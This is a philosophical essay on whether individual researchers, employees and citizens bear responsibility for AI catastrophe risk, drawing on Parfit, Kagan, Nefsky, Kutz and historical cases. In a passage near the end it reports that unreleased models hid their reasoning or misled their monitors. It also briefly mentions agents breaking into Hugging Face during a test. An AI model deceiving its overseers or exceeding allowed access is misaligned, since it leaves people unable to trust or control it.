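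The fifth mistake is the most disputed. Parfit argues that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. If it couldn't, no single unnoticeable turn of the switch would leave the victim worse off, so a thousand turns would leave him no worse off than none, which is absurd. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, finds unnoticed pain hard to believe in. He argues that if you ask the victim after every turn whether he is in pain, he says no at the start and yes at the end, so his answer must change at some point. At least one turn therefore makes a difference he can notice, and each torturer risks making that turn. Nefsky doubts that every such case has a threshold like this.

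Real disasters, such as the Chernobyl explosion and the toxic leak at Bhopal, can cause slight harm to many people as well as obvious harm to some (Shrader-Frechette 1987, *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*). The dispute about unnoticed pain matters little for an AI catastrophe, because everyone would notice the harm. The important question is whether one person could have any real effect on the probability of the catastrophe.

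### The Sunday drive

*It's Not My Fault* (Sinnott-Armstrong, 2005), a paper on climate change, gives the strongest defence of the inefficacy objection. Sinnott-Armstrong asks whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling car on a sunny Sunday afternoon just for fun. He feels that it is, but he tests a series of moral principles and finds none that both explains the feeling and survives scrutiny.

The most obvious principle for judging a single car drive is that people shouldn't harm others. But any particular flood would happen without the drive, and one car isn't enough to change the climate. *Climate change and individual responsibility* (Blog of the APA, 2016) explains why this makes it hard to call the driver a cause of the harm. Sinnott-Armstrong compares the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is about to flood.

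He accepts that an unnecessary contribution can sometimes be a cause. If five people are pushing a car with a passenger locked inside over a cliff, and three would be enough, a sixth who joins in is still to blame. But the sixth person does something unusual and means to cause harm, unlike the Sunday driver, who does something ordinary and means only to enjoy herself.

According to College of Charleston course notes on *It's Not My Fault*, he denies only that a single drive breaks a duty. He allows that it may be morally better not to waste fuel, and that people who regularly waste it should perhaps feel ashamed. He also thinks that people should press their governments to act.

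A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe is much like the Sunday driver. She is doing something ordinary for a harmless purpose, and she is one of a huge number of users. A safety researcher at a company racing to build advanced AI doesn't intend harm either, but few people can do her work, and her employer pays her a high salary because it expects her to affect the result. She can't easily accept that salary and also claim that her work makes no difference. She could still argue that her effect on the model doesn't change the risk of disaster, but she would need evidence.

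### A small chance of making a large difference

Kagan defends consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its results. On this view, an act that changes nothing can't be wrong, so the inefficacy objection is a serious problem for him. He answers that people who say their act makes no difference are usually wrong, because it only *probably* makes none.

His main example is buying a chicken from a factory farm. Suppose a butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens only after he has sold another 25. Your purchase then has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, but if it does, 25 more chickens will suffer. The expected effect of your purchase is therefore one more chicken suffering (1/25 × 25). The size of the crate doesn't matter, because a larger crate lowers the chance of triggering an order and raises the harm by the same factor.

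Suppose *n* people's actions together produce a harm *B* and a benefit *g*, and each person has a 1/*n* chance of triggering the harm. The expected value of one person's act is then (*g* − *B*)/*n*, which is negative whenever the harm is greater than the benefit, no matter how many people take part.

An illustrative case applies this to AI. A firm of 1,000 people will halt a dangerous project if at least 200 of them refuse to work on it. You are one of the 1,000, and you think that every number of other refusers from 0 to 999 is equally likely. Your refusal is decisive only if exactly 199 others refuse, which has a probability of 1/1,000. Halting the project would cut the risk of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people by one percentage point. In expectation, your refusal saves

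1/1,000 × 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000 lives.

You might lose your job for refusing, but hardly anyone would say that a job is worth more than 80,000 lives. The figure would still be 80,000 if the firm halted the project at 50 refusals or 500, since each of those numbers is also one possibility out of 1,000. It is also the average effect per person if everyone refuses, because 80 million lives divided by 1,000 people is 80,000.

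### If you expect only 20 others to refuse

Mark Budolfson objects that people usually know too much for this calculation to work. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson 2018) describes a man called Richard who sells paper T-shirts. Richard prints 20,000 at the start of every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month if he ever sold more than 18,000. If you buy a T-shirt, you could be the customer who makes him print 5,000 more. But his unsold shirts absorb the usual changes in demand, and his sales never come close to 18,000, so the chance is far below 1 in 5,000.

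Budolfson argues that buffers like this are common. Shops throw away some meat, wholesalers sell off what is out of date, and ranchers base their herd size mostly on their land and budget. One person's chance of making a difference therefore depends less on how many people take part than on how far the expected number is from the threshold and how reliable that expectation is.

In the refusal case, suppose you think each of your 999 colleagues has an independent 2% chance of refusing. You expect about 20 refusals, and the chance of exactly 199 is so small that your own refusal saves practically nobody. But the result also depends on how sure you are of this forecast. The last two rows of the table split your confidence between the forecast and having no idea how many will refuse.

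| What you believe about your colleagues | Chance that you are decisive | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Every number of refusers is equally likely | 1 in 1,000 | 80,000 |
| About 20 will refuse, each deciding independently | About 1 in 10¹³⁰ | Practically 0 |
| 99% sure of about 20, otherwise no idea | 1 in 100,000 | 800 |
| 99.99% sure of about 20, otherwise no idea | 1 in 10 million | 8 |

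Even if you are 99.99% confident that refusing makes no difference, it is worth eight lives in expectation. Its expected value falls to almost nothing only if you are even more certain than that, and justifiably so. Kagan could accept this, because he makes the same exception. If someone reliable told you exactly how many chickens the shop would sell that day, and your purchase couldn't affect the order, he would see no objection to buying one. He and Budolfson disagree mainly about how often people are in that position.

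Customers of an AI company deal with it fairly directly, but a subscription of $240 a year is only about one part in 280 million of Anthropic's current revenue. The company also has more demand than it can serve, so if one customer leaves, another will probably use the freed capacity. These are strong buffers against the effect of one person's choice, so Budolfson's objection largely succeeds here.

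Employees know much less about what their colleagues will do. Few of OpenAI's staff could have predicted, a week before Sam Altman's dismissal, that nearly all of them would threaten to leave. However, they stood to gain financially from that threat, and would stand to lose by refusing to work on a profitable model. An employee might reasonably expect few of her colleagues to refuse, but she would struggle to justify being 99.99% confident of it.

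Colleagues also influence one another. Glover describes "spirals", in which the number of people doing something affects how many others do it, as when people sell a falling currency because others are selling. If every refusal prompted 0.9 further refusals on average, one person's refusal would eventually lead to ten, counting her own. Eighteen such refusals would raise the total from 20 to 200. Her refusal couldn't start a spiral if nobody heard about it.

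The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that buffers create less of a difference between individuals and groups than people think. If 20 willing people can't halt the project, refusing is futile for the group as well as for each of them. That seems right, but all 1,000 employees together could still halt it. Parfit thinks that a person who has chosen the best option open to her alone may still have failed to do what she ought, because she ought to have persuaded her colleagues to do something better together if she could. One way would be to collect pledges to refuse that take effect only when 200 people have signed. Signing would be much less risky than refusing alone.

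### When the chances are tiny and the harm is vast

With almost any buffer, the expected effect of one person's action can still be large if the possible harm is large enough. Someone who counts all the people who might live in future could replace the 8 billion lives in the example with trillions. Philosophers disagree about whether this reply is legitimate.

Parfit thinks no chance is too small to count if the stakes are high enough. He says it may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer should certainly worry about the same chance of killing a million. Small chances also add up. If each part of a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, running 1,000 such parts for 1,000 days gives a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe.

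Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) shows where this reasoning can lead. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward the next day. However unlikely Pascal thinks the promise is, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Most people think Pascal should keep his wallet.

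This result is hard to avoid without accepting another strange one. Suppose you can save one life for certain, or ten lives with a probability of 99.9%. The gamble looks better. You can then keep swapping your gamble for one that multiplies the lives by ten and cuts the probability by a thousandth of its value. Each swap looks like an improvement, but after 20,000 of them you have only about a 1 in 500 million chance of saving anyone. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that every theory has one of three unwelcome implications. It implies that we should give up a sure thing for a minute chance of something enormous, that we should sometimes turn down a vastly larger prize to avoid a tiny extra risk of getting nothing, or that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

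A refusal with a 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 100,000, chance of making a difference is nothing like the mugger's offer. People take ordinary precautions against risks of that size, such as wearing a seat belt on a short drive. Expected-value reasoning is much more contested when a customer uses it to justify cancelling her subscription for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving humanity.

Unlike a valve's failure rate, the effect of halting one AI project on the risk of extinction can't be tested. A halt might even raise the risk if a less careful rival took the lead. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the halt lowers the risk by one percentage point and a 40% chance that it raises it by the same amount. Refusing then saves 16,000 lives in expectation instead of 80,000. If the chances are even, it saves none. An employee who cares about results therefore has to investigate whether a halt would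 help, even when the number of lives at stake is large.

### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky says that someone can help to bring about a result without making the difference between success and failure. She rejects the common assumption that an act is useless unless the outcome would have been different without it, so she thinks it is a mistake to look for a decisive act at all.

*Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) adapts another of Parfit's cases to illustrate the problem. Ten thousand people are suffering from thirst in a desert. Ten thousand others each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that will share it out equally. One pint would give each thirsty person about one extra drop, too little to feel. Nefsky argues that adding it could still help.

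On her account, an act can help if, at the time, the effort could still fail partly because too few people act this way and could still succeed partly because enough do. If the outcome is already settled, the act is superfluous. For example, someone who pours a pint into the cart after a rescue helicopter has brought plenty of water isn't helping, although the cart is fuller.

If 300 people end up refusing, no single refusal was decisive, because 299 would also have halted the project. But on this view, each refusal helped while the total was still uncertain, even if it wasn't the 200th.

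The account doesn't fully escape Budolfson's objection, though. Nefsky accepts that the reason to help gets weaker as the outcome becomes more settled. If everyone knows that about 20 people will refuse, it is nearly settled that the project will continue, so the reason to refuse is weak. Hindriks similarly holds in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands* that people have a duty to contribute only if success is likely enough and they can raise its probability to an appropriate extent.

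Critics also ask why helping should matter if it changes nothing, as in the title of *What Is the Point of Helping?*. A believer in expected value can answer that a helpful act matters because it might have made the difference. The two views will give similar advice in most real cases, since an act that can help usually has some chance of being decisive. They differ more in how they explain that advice.

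A safety researcher at a racing company can often help in Nefsky's sense. Whether researchers find a model's dangerous flaws before release may well be uncertain, and may depend on how much testing they do. Each test she runs can help even if a colleague's test would have found the same flaw. Refusing to work on the model could also help, if enough colleagues might join her to delay it. Nefsky's account gives her reasons both to test and to refuse, and she still has to judge which would reduce the risk more.

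A customer has a reason to cancel a subscription if an organised boycott has a real chance of changing the company's policy, because cancelling can help the boycott. The reason is very weak if hardly anyone else is considering cancelling. Nefsky thinks that even where a duty exists, it is "imperfect", which means that people must do their part enough of the time but not at every opportunity. She agrees with Sinnott-Armstrong that one particular Sunday drive isn't wrong. Similarly, a customer who sometimes gave up convenience to support a more careful AI company might meet her duty without avoiding every careless one, though it is hard to say how often would be enough.

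### Complicity through taking part

Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) argues that people are accountable for what they do together if each intends to do their part in a joint project, whether or not any one person's part changes the outcome. One example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many bomber crews took part that the city would have burned even if any one of them had been absent, but each airman intended to help carry out the raid. As Nefsky summarises the view, participants share authorship of the result and can each say "we did it".

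Nefsky raises two problems with this as an answer to the inefficacy objection. Suppose you wonder whether adding your pint of water is any use, and someone replies that you would be doing your part to relieve the thirst. If the pint is useless, adding it doesn't seem to be part of relieving anyone's thirst, so the reply is circular. Kutz could say that you would be doing your part by expressing solidarity, but you could also do that by holding up a supportive banner, without giving any water.

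These problems are more serious when someone is asking why they should join a good project than when they have already joined a harmful one. An airman who bombed Dresden can't clear himself by pointing out that the city was already on fire, because he meant his bombs to add to the damage. Kutz's account therefore explains why participants share the blame better than it explains why outsiders should help.

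The safety researcher probably counts as a participant. If she tests a model so that the company can release it, she knowingly takes part in the release, even if she joined the company to make its products safer. If the model then causes a disaster, she can't excuse herself just by showing that the company would have released it without her. But if the company took a reasonable risk with proper care, it did no wrong for her to share in. A researcher who only publishes methods that any developer can use has a stronger claim to have taken no part in the release.

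Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters doesn't intend to do her part in building the next model, so on Kutz's account she isn't a participant in that project. Some people would still call her complicit because her money supports the company. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, asks whether people are complicit in this way when they buy phones from companies whose suppliers mistreat workers. Budolfson's buffers are a problem for this kind of complicity too, because it is hard to say that a purchase supports a company if it can't be expected to change what the company earns or does.

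Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren try to include such customers by dropping the requirement of intention. Their account includes anyone who adds to something that causes harm when enough people add to it, such as the money that pays for training. Nefsky objects that adding to the total gives a person no moral reason to act differently if the addition is useless. Kutz's narrower account seems more plausible for ordinary users, though it would still include a customer who subscribed to help the company win the race.

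## What researchers and employees owe

People who build frontier AI do more to bring about the next model than people who only use the current one, so they may have special duties. These are duties that come with a person's role or history and go beyond what everyone owes. For example, a lifeguard must watch the water, while other swimmers only have to help if they notice someone in trouble.

### Why builders might owe more

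People who build AI help to cause the risk, and most people think the duty not to harm others is stricter than the duty to help them. A mechanic may not return a car with the brakes half finished, even though nobody has to spend a weekend repairing a stranger's brakes. Almost everyone contributes to AI somehow, including the electricians who wire data centres and long-dead mathematicians, so contributing seems to create a special duty only if it is knowing and fairly direct. A researcher who makes a model better at hacking knows she is adding to the risk, whereas an electrician's cables would work equally well in a hospital. Even then, the researcher does wrong only if the risk is unreasonable. Chemists who develop vaccines know that a few patients will react badly, and hardly anyone thinks they should stop.

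Builders also know more than the public. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). An outsider could have guessed this but not confirmed it. However, knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on how governments or rival companies will behave, and researchers who see the same test results disagree about what to do. So what builders know is a stronger argument for a duty to tell people what the tests show than for a duty to act on their own forecasts.

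Builders' skills are scarce, so employers listen to them. In 2023 OpenAI's staff helped to get their chief executive reinstated within five days. This power may not last. If Claude already leads a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, as the company says, managers may eventually be able to give a model the work that an employee refuses to do. While builders have this power, it makes the duties they have for other reasons more demanding and more urgent. Power alone can't explain why they owe more than other people, since a senator may have more of it.

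Many people who build AI own shares that will make them rich if their company succeeds. This gives them a reason to doubt their own judgment, since an engineer who can pay off her mortgage if a release goes ahead is badly placed to judge whether it should. It is a weaker reason to make them pay for the harm AI causes. It seems fair that people who gain from a risk should pay for it, but a San Francisco landlord who rents to engineers also gains, without creating any risk, and compensation is no use after an extinction.

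### Pressure, uncertainty and division of labour

An excuse reduces the blame for an act without making the act right. Pressure is a better excuse the more refusing would harm the person. An engineer whose visa depends on her job has a much better excuse than a co-founder with billions of dollars in shares. Most frontier researchers could find other well-paid work, so pressure excuses them less than it would excuse a factory worker with no savings.

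Uncertainty excuses people who couldn't have foreseen a danger, but not someone who believes there is a one-in-ten chance of disaster. A pharmacist who thinks a bottle has a one-in-ten chance of containing poison can't hand it over and plead that she wasn't sure. Uncertainty is a better excuse for choosing the wrong remedy. A researcher who stays at a company to improve safety, and turns out to have helped it speed up its work, may have made a reasonable mistake.

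Division of labour is often a good excuse. A surgeon doesn't have to check the anaesthetist's gas supply, because a qualified person does. A researcher who works on pretraining can leave security to the security team. But the excuse works only if the other team can do its job, and given Hubinger's statement, Anthropic's staff can't assume that when the job involves superintelligence. For them it is probably the weakest of the three excuses.

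### Do scientists answer only for their research?

The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in *Scientists and Social Responsibility* (1947) that scientists have no special responsibility for how society uses their discoveries. They often can't predict the uses, and holding them responsible for every use would take away the freedom that good research requires. On this view, researchers owe the public honest results, and governments decide what to do with them.

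The philosopher Heather Douglas replied in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003) that scientists have the same duty as everyone else not to be reckless or negligent. They could pass that duty to others only by letting outsiders supervise their work closely, and they would then lose the freedom Bridgman wanted to protect.

Bridgman's view is most convincing when a discovery comes long before its use. The chemists who discovered nuclear fission in 1938 weren't building anything, whereas frontier developers are building products. Their experiments can also do harm themselves, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

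Many AI researchers seem to reject the narrow view too. Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading conferences. A strong majority wanted institutions to review research for possible harm before publication, and an overwhelming majority opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. The survey dates from 2019, however, and researchers who disapprove of a project in a questionnaire might still agree to work on it.

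### George the chemist

Bernard Williams (1973) invented the best-known case about replaceability in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*. George, an unemployed chemist with small children, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. An older colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who would pursue the research more eagerly.

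If only results matter, George should obviously take the job, because his family would have an income and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams thinks this answer leaves out George's integrity, meaning the deep commitments around which a person builds a life. He rejects the idea that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If George had to drop his commitments whenever someone else's plans made that useful, his actions would no longer be his own.

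Critics answer that George may be protecting his conscience at the expense of the people the weapons will kill. Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs other considerations. In another of his examples, a traveller, Jim, can save 19 of 20 captives by shooting one, and Williams thought Jim probably should. The more certain and serious the harm George could prevent, the harder it is to defend his refusal. Integrity can also be a reason to take the job, if George cares most about preventing the use of such weapons and could do that from inside.

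Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, described the same reasoning among his former colleagues. He said they understood the risks but believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. Coxon thought it took extraordinary confidence to rule out every better path, according to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. AI researchers are usually guessing about who would do the work if they refused, whereas George's colleague knew who would get the job if George turned it down.

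### What a replacement changes

Suppose a researcher's work would make a dangerous model arrive ten days sooner. If she refuses to do it, her replacement will do 90% as much and make the model arrive nine days sooner. Her refusal therefore delays the model by only one day.

This calculation assumes the replacement starts immediately. If the work takes a year and the company needs three months to find someone, the replacement contributes only 6.75 days (0.75 × 9), and the refusal delays the model by 3.25 days.

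When a researcher quits, the industry's loss also depends on where her replacement comes from. Suppose her company hires someone 90% as productive from a second AI company. The second company replaces him with someone 90% as productive as he was, from a third company, which then hires someone 90% as productive again from outside the industry. The three companies lose 10%, 9% and 8.1% of the first researcher's contribution, or 27.1% in total. The longer the chain, the closer the industry comes to losing everything she would have contributed. An employee who worries about the whole industry should therefore count the losses at other companies as well as her own employer's.

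Replacements can differ in character as well as in productivity. If George's eager rival would do 120% as much, refusing would speed up the model by two days. Or suppose the first researcher has a 50% chance of reporting a dangerous flaw, and her replacement has only a 20% chance. A one-day delay might not make up for that difference. If cautious people keep leaving, a company's staff will become less cautious on average, and later warnings will get less support.

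The 10% figure also leaves out any colleagues who refuse because she did. If one equally productive colleague joins her, the delay doubles.

If someone else would do 90% of a researcher's work on making models more capable after she quit, someone else may also do 90% of her safety work. She can't say both that her dangerous work makes no difference because she is replaceable and that the company needs her to stay for safety, unless she has evidence that few people can do the safety work and many can do the rest.

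### When a whole profession holds back

Replaceability matters much less if everyone who could do the work agrees not to. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that uranium might sustain a chain reaction and make a bomb possible. He asked physicists in other countries to keep their results secret so that Germany wouldn't learn of them. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris declined and published, and Szilard and Enrico Fermi then published too. Within days of a paper from Paris that April, two chemists in Hamburg told the German army that a new explosive might be possible.

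Secrecy worked better once the war had begun. From 1940 American physicists and journals held back papers on fission, including Fermi's evidence that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

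The biologists who paused some experiments with recombined DNA in 1974 had more success. As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the pause. At Asilomar the next year, about 140 scientists agreed that riskier experiments should take place in more secure laboratories, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned this principle into rules for the research it funded. It relaxed them over the following years, as the feared accidents didn't happen. It helped that the pause was short and covered specific experiments, and that laboratories could lose their grants for breaking the later rules. The Asilomar scientists also didn't address deliberate misuse of their discoveries, which would have been much harder to agree on.

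### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later reported 1,324. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it.

The signatories warned that AI could soon improve faster than people's ability "to understand or control the resulting systems", as quoted in 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. That headline goes further than the letter, in which the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) describes these as tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. Reece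 (2026) quotes the signatories as writing that society may need "the option to buy time".

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing therefore took little courage at those two companies, and the letter is weak evidence that employees will oppose their employers. None of the signatories promised to refuse any work. But an employee who worried alone in June could see by August that more than a thousand colleagues shared her concern, which should make it easier to organise more demanding action.

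### Four things an employee can do

An employee who thinks her company is taking unreasonable risks can stay and try to influence it, refuse certain work, leave, or disclose what she knows. She can combine these options, and each has different requirements.

| Course | What it needs in order to succeed |
|---|---|
| Stay and influence | Access to the people who decide, and a reason for them to listen |
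| Refuse certain work | Enough colleagues who also refuse, or skills the company can't quickly replace |
| Leave | A departure that slows the project or that people hear about |
| Disclose | Evidence others can check, someone able to act on it, and protection from retaliation |

### Staying to argue

When the physicist James Franck joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, he got a promise that he could give a senior official his views on the bomb's use. In June 1945 he and six colleagues in Chicago wrote the Franck Report. They urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning, and to demonstrate it first in a desert or on a barren island. They also predicted a nuclear arms race.

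Franck took the report to Washington, but it is doubtful whether Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, ever read it. Four senior physicists, including Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use of the bomb. The United States bombed Hiroshima eight weeks after the report.

Franck had access but no leverage, because the bomb was nearly finished and the army no longer needed the Chicago scientists. If they had made their demands in 1943, refusing to continue might have delayed the project by months, though they might also have been less willing to refuse while they still feared a German bomb. AI researchers who plan to object only when a model becomes dangerous could make the same mistake, especially if that model can do much of their work. The Chicago scientists had more influence after the war, when they and others successfully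 lobbied Congress to put atomic energy under civilian control.

Some staff at AI companies already disagree about what to do when models seem unsafe. In late November Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release some models. The sources said that models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Several feared that executives no longer understood the danger and would put profit first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI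 and Anthropic models*.

The two dozen unnamed people who agreed to talk to journalists aren't a representative sample of the staff, so the report doesn't show how common their views are. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. If that is right, an employee who persuades her managers not to release a model has only partly succeeded, because the company could still use the model for research.

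Anthropic announced its training delay soon afterwards. Arguments from staff may have contributed, but outsiders can't tell. More generally, an employee who stays and prevents a disaster usually can't prove it, and one who achieves nothing can easily persuade herself that things would have been worse without her. Employees can guard against this self-deception by deciding in advance what change they expect to see, and by when, if their presence is helping.

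### Refusing certain work

In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Petitions rarely change a company's policy, but this one led Google to decide not to renew its contract and to promise not to develop AI for weapons.

The Google employees who refused to work on the Pentagon's project didn't stop it. The Pentagon found other contractors, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. The refusal kept Google's staff out of the work for a few years, so it succeeded only if that was their aim. Similarly, if only one company's employees refuse to work on a dangerous AI model, another company could still build it.

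Refusing to do a piece of work is most likely to reduce danger when the work is hard to reassign and the demand is specific. If a team refuses to begin a training run until the monitoring works, managers can end the dispute by fixing the monitoring. Colleagues who don't want to halt AI altogether can also support the team, because the refusal doesn't extend to the rest of the company's work.

### Leaving

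The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In late 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up on building one, and he left. As far as anyone knows, no other scientist left the project for moral reasons. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell colleagues why he was going. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

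His departure had no visible effect on the bomb. One physicist among thousands of people was easy to do without, and because he kept silent, he couldn't influence the others. He had more effect later as a campaigner. He helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation.

Coxon, by contrast, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He had been at Anthropic for four months and would have needed six to receive any of its shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so his criticism of that company went against his financial interest.

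The money he gave up makes his warning more credible, but the warning was about the future and isn't evidence of wrongdoing. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to compete, but he feared that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he asked other researchers to demand different conditions, and suggested agreements between companies or a temporary ban on improving models' abilities.

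Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger, but Hubinger stayed at Anthropic. Both men could be acting reasonably. Hubinger leads a team whose work might reduce the risk, while Coxon specialised in making models more capable, so his departure probably hurt Anthropic's safety work less than Hubinger's would have. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his call for the whole industry to slow down. The resignation may have influenced him, but he had already signed the July letter and cited other reasons for his proposal.

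### Disclosing a danger

Employees risk their jobs, and sometimes their savings, when they disclose a danger. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he put nearly $2 million of shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on its exit agreements, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

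That June, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies published a letter asking for the right to warn the public. The Hill reported that six of them stayed anonymous. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024) explains that current OpenAI staff feared retaliation. The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were legal.

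California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. Since January it has forbidden frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel. If an employee shows that the company broke these rules, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The employee can sue the company, according to National Law Review's *Client Alert* (2026).

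But SB 53 covers only dangers that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, along with breaches of the law itself. It protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A pretraining researcher who discovered a danger by accident might not be covered, though other California law would protect her if she reported a crime. SB 53 also doesn't protect someone who goes straight to the press or posts on X. Illinois has passed its own protections, which take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

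Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would go further by protecting AI workers throughout the country who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In late September, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

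Even under a strong law, retaliation can be hard to prove. In January OpenAI dismissed a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that cases like this discourage other employees from speaking up, because almost nobody outside the company can tell whether it retaliated.

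Legal protection also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on a report. A report is most useful if it goes to an official who can inspect the model or stop its use, but few American officials can do either. The employee must also avoid causing harm through the report itself. She can usually explain that a safety test failed without publishing the model's weights or instructions for misusing it.

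### Who elected the engineers?

Some people think employees shouldn't use their position to decide what happens to AI. Nobody elected them, and they are richer, younger and more interested in technology than most of the public. If they halted a model that could help cure diseases, patients would have no say in the decision. Critics of the Maven petition similarly thought Google's engineers shouldn't obstruct an elected government's defence policy.

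But nobody elected the executives either. Coxon argued that a private company shouldn't start such a gamble from its own internal chat. If no public authority has made a decision, an employee who keeps working is helping to carry out her employer's decision rather than leaving it to voters.

An employee who quits controls only her own labour, and her employer can look for someone else. The objection becomes stronger when staff are so hard to replace that their refusal would end the project, which is also when refusal works best. It is strongest against secret sabotage, because the public can neither see it nor reverse it. It hardly counts against disclosure, because voters need to know about a danger before they can decide what to do about it.

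The dispute over recombinant DNA shows how researchers can raise an alarm and leave the final decision to the public. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of Harvard's planned experiments and appointed a board of residents who didn't work in the field. The board listened to scientists on both sides for months, then recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards, and the council agreed. But a process like that takes time, and an employee whose manager wants to start a training run tomorrow must decide for herself whether to help.

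## What citizens owe

Most people will never work at an AI company, where they could refuse to help with a training run or argue with a manager. But they vote, pay for chatbots and save for retirement, and in doing so help sustain the system in which companies build frontier AI. In the years before her death in 2006, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young worked on a similar question about what shoppers in rich countries owe the people who sew their clothes.

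### Young's social connection model

*Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) describes how the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes from the Philippines. An importer passed the retailer's specifications to a Philippine exporter, who hired a contractor, who used many small factories and people sewing at home. Workers in factories like these were often as young as 13 or 14, and typically worked 10 to 16 hours a day in busy seasons. A factory owner could often plausibly say that paying them more would put him out of business.

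Young calls this a structural injustice. It exists when social processes put large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving other people power or an abundance of those means. People can cause it unintentionally by pursuing ordinary aims within accepted rules.

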